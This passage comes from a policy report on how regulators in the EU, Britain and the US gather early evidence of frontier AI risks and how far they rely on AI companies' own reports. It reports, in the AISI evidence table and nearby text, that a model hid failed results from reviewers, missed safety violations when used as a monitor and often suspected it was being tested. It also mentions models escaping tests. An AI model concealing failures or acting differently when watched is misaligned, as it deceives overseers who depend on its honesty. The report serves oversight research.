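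| Market restriction (Article 93) | Limits on sale, withdrawal or recall | The same, where milder measures would not be enough |

Under Article 93, the office can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This can delay action, because the office may have to wait for an evaluation even when it already has strong evidence from elsewhere.

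Article 93 also allows a quicker route. The office can open a structured dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter. A company might agree to delay a release or use a filter to restrict a model's hacking abilities, without either side having to prove how dangerous the model is. This route suits moderately strong evidence, provided the commitments are specific enough to check. Christoph warns that if the office accepted vague assurances, providers would conclude that it doesn't want a confrontation.

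Formal action against a large technology company tends to be slow. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. A provider could release several generations of models in that time.

### The AI Office's first requests

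The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the contents less simple than the title suggests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler also describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

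The requests show that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and as posing systemic risk, written the documentation, and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet its requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

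In May, Christoph said the office could begin by routinely questioning all the Code's signatories or by waiting for a particular failure. The August requests look much closer to routine questioning. Routine questions are useful for early warning because they give the office a baseline, so that a later change in a company's answers stands out. They also let the office ask about a suspected capability without revealing that anyone has tipped it off. The October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models were instead a response to known incidents.

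### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Britain has no equivalent of Articles 91 to 93, but in November its government had to decide how to respond to an uncertain warning. In a four-page letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI systems may soon improve themselves without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times quotes them as saying that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

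Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, report the evidence behind the warning. It came from different sources and varied in strength:

| Claim | Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's hacking ability is growing faster | The length of task that models can complete was doubling every eight months; by February it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since have improved faster still | AISI |
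| AI can't yet be trusted to check AI | GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers; it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it was shown the written reasoning as well | AISI, testing OpenAI's model |
| AI is doing more of the work of building AI | AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February; OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | The companies |
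| Capabilities could outgrow human control | A judgment based on the rest | AISI's directors |

The third claim matters most to the warning about self-improvement, but its evidence is the least independent. Two companies reported a similar change, which is better than one, but both may want to look advanced. The second claim relies on tests, and in 85% of runs GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently at work.

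The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. That is candid but hard to use, because one minister might read it as a 10% chance and another as 60%, which would justify very different policies. A rough probability range, a date, and a list of results that would change the directors' minds would have helped. They wrote more firmly that no currently known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and a reader can accept that statement without accepting the forecast.

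Burnham published the letter the next day and told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact's four aims would be human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14–15 December. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the AI minister advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

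The letter was not solely responsible. The attack on the work and pensions ministry had just forced services offline, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The government had also promised in September to work towards standards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which adds that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

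None of these steps forces a provider to do anything. They are cheap and easy to reverse, which is about right for a forecast that its authors call highly uncertain. But AISI's measurements of hacking ability are much more reliable than the forecast and could have supported a stronger step, such as a legal duty to give AISI access before a release.

### A weekly council

In Britain, a letter brought the evidence together once, but a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA has proposed doing so every week. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the former official describes an AI risks council where technical leaders from the main American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models.

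At each meeting the council would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals and ask what the government should do now if it were true. It would write a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, what the council did not know, and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and decide what to do. That official could order more government tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The proposal needs no new agency or law and builds on a similar group that CISA ran for cyberthreats.

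Giving one person the decision is the best part of the plan. The FDA had a worrying trial result about Vioxx for four years, and a weekly meeting with a named decision-maker would at least have made it harder to leave the matter unresolved. Starting from the most dangerous explanation could lead the council to overrate weak signals, although the requirement to list evidence against each scenario should help. The council would also hear about unreleased models mainly from the companies that built them. If three members mentioned the same Anthropic result, someone would need to make sure the assessment counted it only once.

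### Acting early or waiting

The former CISA head argues for acting early because, if the worst outcomes are preventable, the moment to prevent them will come before the evidence is complete. This is more pressing with AI than it was with cars or medicines, because no regulator can recall the copies of a dangerous open-weight model once someone publishes it, while a delayed release can go ahead a month later. The first steps also take little effort, so even ten unnecessary inquiries for every useful one may be well worth making.

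To support the case, the former official cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, all of which followed warnings. These examples don't show how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. In the calculation with 1,000 models, a regulator that restricted every model with the first warning sign would be wrong 98 times out of 110.

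Such mistakes are the main reason to wait. A restriction also hurts defenders. In June, for example, ENISA lost the access to Mythos that it was expecting because of American export controls. Repeated false alarms would make companies less willing to share early results and politicians less willing to believe the next warning. And better evidence may be only days away, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

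How long a regulator can reasonably wait for more evidence depends on what could happen in the meantime. If a test will take a week and the model is still on the provider's own servers, the regulator loses little by asking for a short delay to run it. If the provider is about to publish the weights, a week is too long, and a temporary halt may be justified at a much lower probability of danger. The case for acting on existing evidence is also stronger when a biological test would take months.

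Officials are less likely to explain away an unwelcome score or overreact to a frightening headline if they decide in advance how they will respond. Bova and colleagues suggest registering tests beforehand, along with the results to expect if current estimates of danger are right and if they are too low. The AI Office could add a response to each result, for example by committing to open an evaluation if a model passes a given private hacking test.

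## How can one tell whether a regulator relies too much on the firms it oversees?

A regulator relies too much on the firms it oversees when it couldn't tell if their information was wrong or incomplete. Every regulator uses information from these firms, and usually it should. A provider has already paid for its tests, and it ran them on a model that few others could use. A regulator that repeated them all would spend most of its budget confirming accurate results.

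Suppose a provider reports that its model passes a hacking test 10% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A regulator that only files the report won't discover the error, but one that reruns the test ten times will see about six successes instead of one and question the report. Omissions are harder to notice, because a regulator can't rerun a test that the provider didn't mention, just as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq couldn't check material that Iraq hadn't declared.

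### Capture, information capture and plain dependence

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains that in most traditional accounts, capture depends on winning over officials, for example with contributions or the promise of a later job.

Regulatory capture is difficult to diagnose from outside. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig as a fairly clear case, because the agency failed abjectly to protect the public and the industry had considerable influence over it. But when an agency adopts a policy that companies like, it may have done so because the policy is good.

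The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, objects that the chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. The letter calls this a clear conflict of interest and asks what safeguards the government had put in place. ARIA doesn't regulate AI, and a conflict of interest isn't evidence that anyone has acted improperly. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) urges the government to guard against regulatory capture because developers of open and closed models wanted different rules, each to suit themselves.

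Wagner studies information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by burying the regulator in material. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much a company can send. As the file grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it and drop out. Officials are left with a lopsided record and threats of lawsuits, mostly from industry. This can happen even if the officials are determined to resist and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Courts avoid some of the problem by limiting the length of briefs, which forces lawyers to pick out what matters.

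Wagner studied pollution rules, but a provider could also overwhelm an AI regulator with information. It could answer a question about hacking with thousands of pages of transcripts, and an official with a week to read them would probably rely on the provider's summary. Outside critics normally help officials find the weak points in a file, but they can't read a confidential one. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking for the most alarming result first, with the transcripts available on request.

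A regulator is dependent on a firm when it has nothing to compare the firm's report with, even if the regulator is honest and well organised and the report is clear and only ten pages long. It needs another source of evidence, which rules about outside jobs and page limits don't provide.

### Five measures of reliance

A regulator could track its dependence with five figures, calculated each year:

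| Measure | Calculation | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-first share | Hazards first raised by an independent signal, divided by all known hazards | It falls if providers become more candid |
| Median lead time | The middle value of the lead times for all known hazards | Leaving out hazards that only one side found |
| Reproduction share | Provider claims that the regulator has confirmed with its own tests, divided by all the claims it relies on | Checking only the easy claims |
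| Disagreement | The gap between the regulator's result and the provider's, including its direction | Copying the provider's method, and so its errors |
| Visibility after withdrawal | Hazards the regulator would still have known about without voluntary cooperation, divided by all known hazards | Counting evidence that would have arrived too late |

The independent-first share is the easiest measure to misread, because it can fall when providers report faster. Suppose a regulator learned of ten hazards last year, four of them first from independent signals, for a share of 40%. If providers began reporting every hazard the day they found it, the share could fall to zero even though the regulator would be better informed. A low share is much more worrying if providers' reports also arrive late.

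Another problem is that some hazards have only one date, so their lead time can't be calculated. Suppose an independent signal came 30 days before the provider's report for one hazard, 5 days before for another, and 10 and 40 days after for two more. The regulator found a fifth hazard by itself, and the provider never reported it. That hazard belongs at the top of the list, as the longest lead, which makes the median 5 days. If the regulator left it out, the median would be −2.5 days and its detection would look worse than it was. For the same reason, hazards that no independent channel found belong at the bottom.

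The regulator should choose at random which claims to test for the reproduction share. If a provider makes 40 claims about a model's safety and the regulator tests ten and confirms them all, the share is 25%. At 95% confidence, up to nine of the 40 claims could still be wrong. If the provider chose the ten, the regulator would learn almost nothing about the other 30.

When a regulator's test results differ from the provider's, the direction of the differences usually matters more than their size. Chance and small differences in method should push results both ways. If the two differ on eight tests and the provider's figure is more reassuring every time, chance is a poor explanation, since a fair coin has only a 1 in 256 chance of landing heads eight times in a row. Perfect agreement isn't always good news, because both testers may have made the same mistake.

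To measure how much they would still see if providers stopped cooperating, officials could go through last year's hazards and cross out all the evidence that depended on a provider's goodwill, such as borrowed models, private briefings and voluntary reports. They would keep anything they could have legally demanded and received in time, since a document that arrives after six months of argument may be useless. They should repeat the exercise separately for unreleased models, where they will usually have much less evidence left.

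### Estimating the hazards that nobody has found

All five measures cover only hazards that someone has found. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch later. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. (The name of the method, capture–recapture, has nothing to do with regulatory capture.)

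A regulator can use two lists of hazards instead of two catches of fish. Suppose providers report 20 hazards in a year, independent channels find 12, and 8 hazards are on both lists. The independent channels found 8 of the providers' 20, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all hazards, then their 12 are 40% of the total, which makes the total

20 × 12 / 8 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 12 − 8 = 24 different hazards, so there are an estimated 6 that nobody has seen.

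The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from 24, the number already known, to about 37. Matching the lists is also difficult, because a provider and a researcher may describe the same hazard in different words. If the analysts miss one match, the overlap falls to 7 and the estimate rises to 34.

The calculation also assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, some hazards are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, of which 20 are easy and 40 are hard:

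| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Providers find | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Independent channels find | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both find | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 30, but there are 36 unseen hazards instead of 6. The independent channels found half of the providers' easy hazards and none of their hard ones. The easy hazards made both channels look more thorough than they were.

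This bias is likely with AI because thousands of people can find a jailbreak in a public chatbot, but hardly anyone outside the company can find a new ability in a model that only its staff use. Copying also makes the estimate too low, because a researcher who looks for a hazard after reading the provider's announcement adds to the overlap without having found the hazard independently.

The estimate can also be too high, because the lists will barely overlap if providers mostly report agents that escape from tests and outsiders mostly report criminals misusing public models. A regulator should therefore compare lists that cover the same kind of hazard in the same models, and remove any finding that one side got from the other.

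### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Finance has better data on this question than AI does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits, because a fraud at a large company almost always leads to one. They excluded cases that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which left 216. Then they read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

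About 30% of the frauds came out through the company itself, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for medicines or energy | 13% |
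| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC had the clearest duty to look for fraud, yet together they exposed less than a fifth of these cases. No group exposed more than 17%, so a regulator that depended on any one of them would have missed most of the cases.

The auditors had a good reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with around 15% when someone else exposed it. Contracted AI evaluators are in a similar position.

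Employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they could earn a reward. People who reveal fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with only 14% in other industries. Without a reward, employees had little reason to come forward. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that new legal protection for whistleblowers after the Enron scandal made a difference. This is discouraging for the AI laws in California and Europe, which rely heavily on protection, although the study covered only the first few years of the American rules.

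The 2009 study could not count frauds that nobody exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated these from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American companies, including Enron. The collapse was a natural experiment in much closer scrutiny, because Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

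The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, when the extra scrutiny started, and that came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's clients, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

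The answer was about one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The researchers then estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Both figures cover alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle before a verdict.

The result assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The researchers checked eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between Andersen's former clients and other companies. The main weakness is the small number of frauds, only 21 in one of the two measures behind the one-third estimate. The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because even the extra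 scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

An AI regulator could run a similar experiment on purpose. Five models and the fourteen capabilities in the EU's Code of Practice make 70 combinations. Suppose the regulator picks 14 of these at random, tests them intensively, and finds a serious hazard in 6, or 43%. In the other 56, routine oversight finds a serious hazard in 8, or 14%. Routine oversight would then catch about a third of what intensive testing would find. These numbers are invented, and a real result from so few combinations would be very uncertain. But because the regulator chose the 14 at random, it wouldn't have to argue about whether the two groups were alike to begin with.

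### The EU, Britain and the United States

No public body appears to publish the records that an outsider would need to calculate these measures. Five of the better-dated cases give a rough idea of how someone relying on public evidence would have done. The lead times compare the first outside evidence with the provider's own announcement or warning:

| Capability | First outside evidence | Lead time |
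|---|---|---|
| Finding serious software flaws, 2026 | AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws | 9 days |
| Breaking into a company's network, 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement | 5 days |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, 2026 | AISI's test results | −6 days |
| Troubleshooting virus experiments, 2025 | The Virology Capabilities Test | About −2 months |
| Carrying out most of an espionage campaign, 2025 | None before or soon after Anthropic's report | None |

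An independent signal came first in 2 of the 5 cases, and the median lead time is −6 days. If we exclude AISI's result because Anthropic supplied the model for testing, the median falls to about −2 months. The five cases were chosen because they have good dates, so they can't represent all hazards. The large change from one exclusion shows that a regulator would have to define an independent signal carefully.

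The three main testing arrangements are dependent in different ways:

| | What it has tested | What outsiders can't tell | What it would keep if providers stopped helping voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | It had no access to Mythos in the spring, and ENISA later got a newer version | How providers answered its requests, and which answers it has verified | Legal power to demand documents and access to released models |
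| UK's AISI | Many closed and open-weight models, some before release | How many of its findings the companies already had | Open-weight models and public versions of closed ones |
| US federal testing | Open-weight models, and closed ones by agreement | The results of classified tests | The same models as AISI, plus export controls as a means of pressure |

AISI has the best public record of checking what providers say, thanks to its tests of Mythos Preview and the Astra models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. This is good evidence that AISI's testing is useful, but we can't calculate the independent-first share without knowing how many of those vulnerabilities the companies had already found. AISI may have mainly confirmed their work, or it may have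 found problems they had missed.

AISI's obvious weakness is that companies can withdraw their cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill, and Anthropic showed in September that it could release a model without an AISI test. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that had already found that the institute, then only months old, had been unable to test some developers' models before release.

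The AI Office is in nearly the opposite position, with strong powers and less capacity to use them. Christoph cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice, while the others can expect more requests for information. This is a sensible reward for signing, but it could mean that the office checks the largest providers' claims less often, because most of them have signed. Checking a random selection of claims from every provider would avoid that.

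The United States is the hardest to judge from outside. CAISI tested DeepSeek and Kimi models without needing any provider's permission, so this part of its work would continue if providers stopped cooperating. For closed models, federal testers depend on agreements with providers, and their results may be classified. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could calculate the measures in private and publish only the totals.

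### Parliament's case against voluntary access

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but argues that a voluntary system has three weaknesses. Companies may not let AISI test new models before they release them, they may not disclose incidents, and nobody has to act if AISI judges a model less safe than its developer does.

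If AISI and a provider disagree about how dangerous a model is, AISI can publish its result or tell ministers, but it can't delay the release. The committee therefore argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable.

The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It rightly separates the lack of legal powers to access models from the lack of independent verification of safety claims. A regulator with access to a model but no staff or private tests would still have to take the provider's word. Other gaps include no compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. If Parliament closed those two, Britain would have other sources of evidence when access failed.

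A British law would have limits. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then release its model there later or not at all.

The committee's own inquiry included an easy way to check what companies say. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and government officials. The former employees may have had grievances, but their evidence let the MPs ask questions that the companies had not chosen. A regulator could also hear from former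 employees before accepting a provider's safety report.

### The case for relying on providers

Providers know their models best because they can watch them throughout training, read all the internal logs and talk to the people who built them. In the fraud research, access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, though this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the largest cases. Companies also revealed nearly a third of the frauds themselves. A regulator that dismissed every company report would lose a lot of true information.

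Suspicion can also make companies less candid. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack without being legally required to, and California sued it four months later. The lawsuit may be justified, but another company's lawyers could conclude that it's safer to say less. AISI, which can't punish anyone, was testing Mythos Preview while European regulators were still asking for access, presumably in part because the developer trusted AISI.

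Regulators can encourage companies to report problems without giving up their own checks. The law could set a low penalty, or none, for a problem that a company reports promptly, and a much higher one for a problem it conceals. Companies would then have a reason to report early, but the higher penalty would deter concealment only if the regulator had some chance of discovering it. A company could also use a prompt report to escape responsibility for carelessness, so the lower penalty should not excuse any harm the problem causes.

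The objection about scarce experts is harder to answer. Christoph says very few independent evaluators can assess frontier models. If all governments repeated every provider's tests, they would take up those experts' time and learn little.

But a regulator doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose three of a provider's 40 safety claims are false. If the regulator checks ten at random, the chance that it misses all three is

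(30 / 40) × (29 / 39) × (28 / 38) ≈ 41%

So the regulator has a 59% chance of catching at least one false claim by repeating a quarter of the work, provided its tests are good enough to recognise one. The provider doesn't know which ten the regulator will choose, so it has a reason to be careful with all 40. The experts can spend the rest of their time on tests the provider hasn't run.
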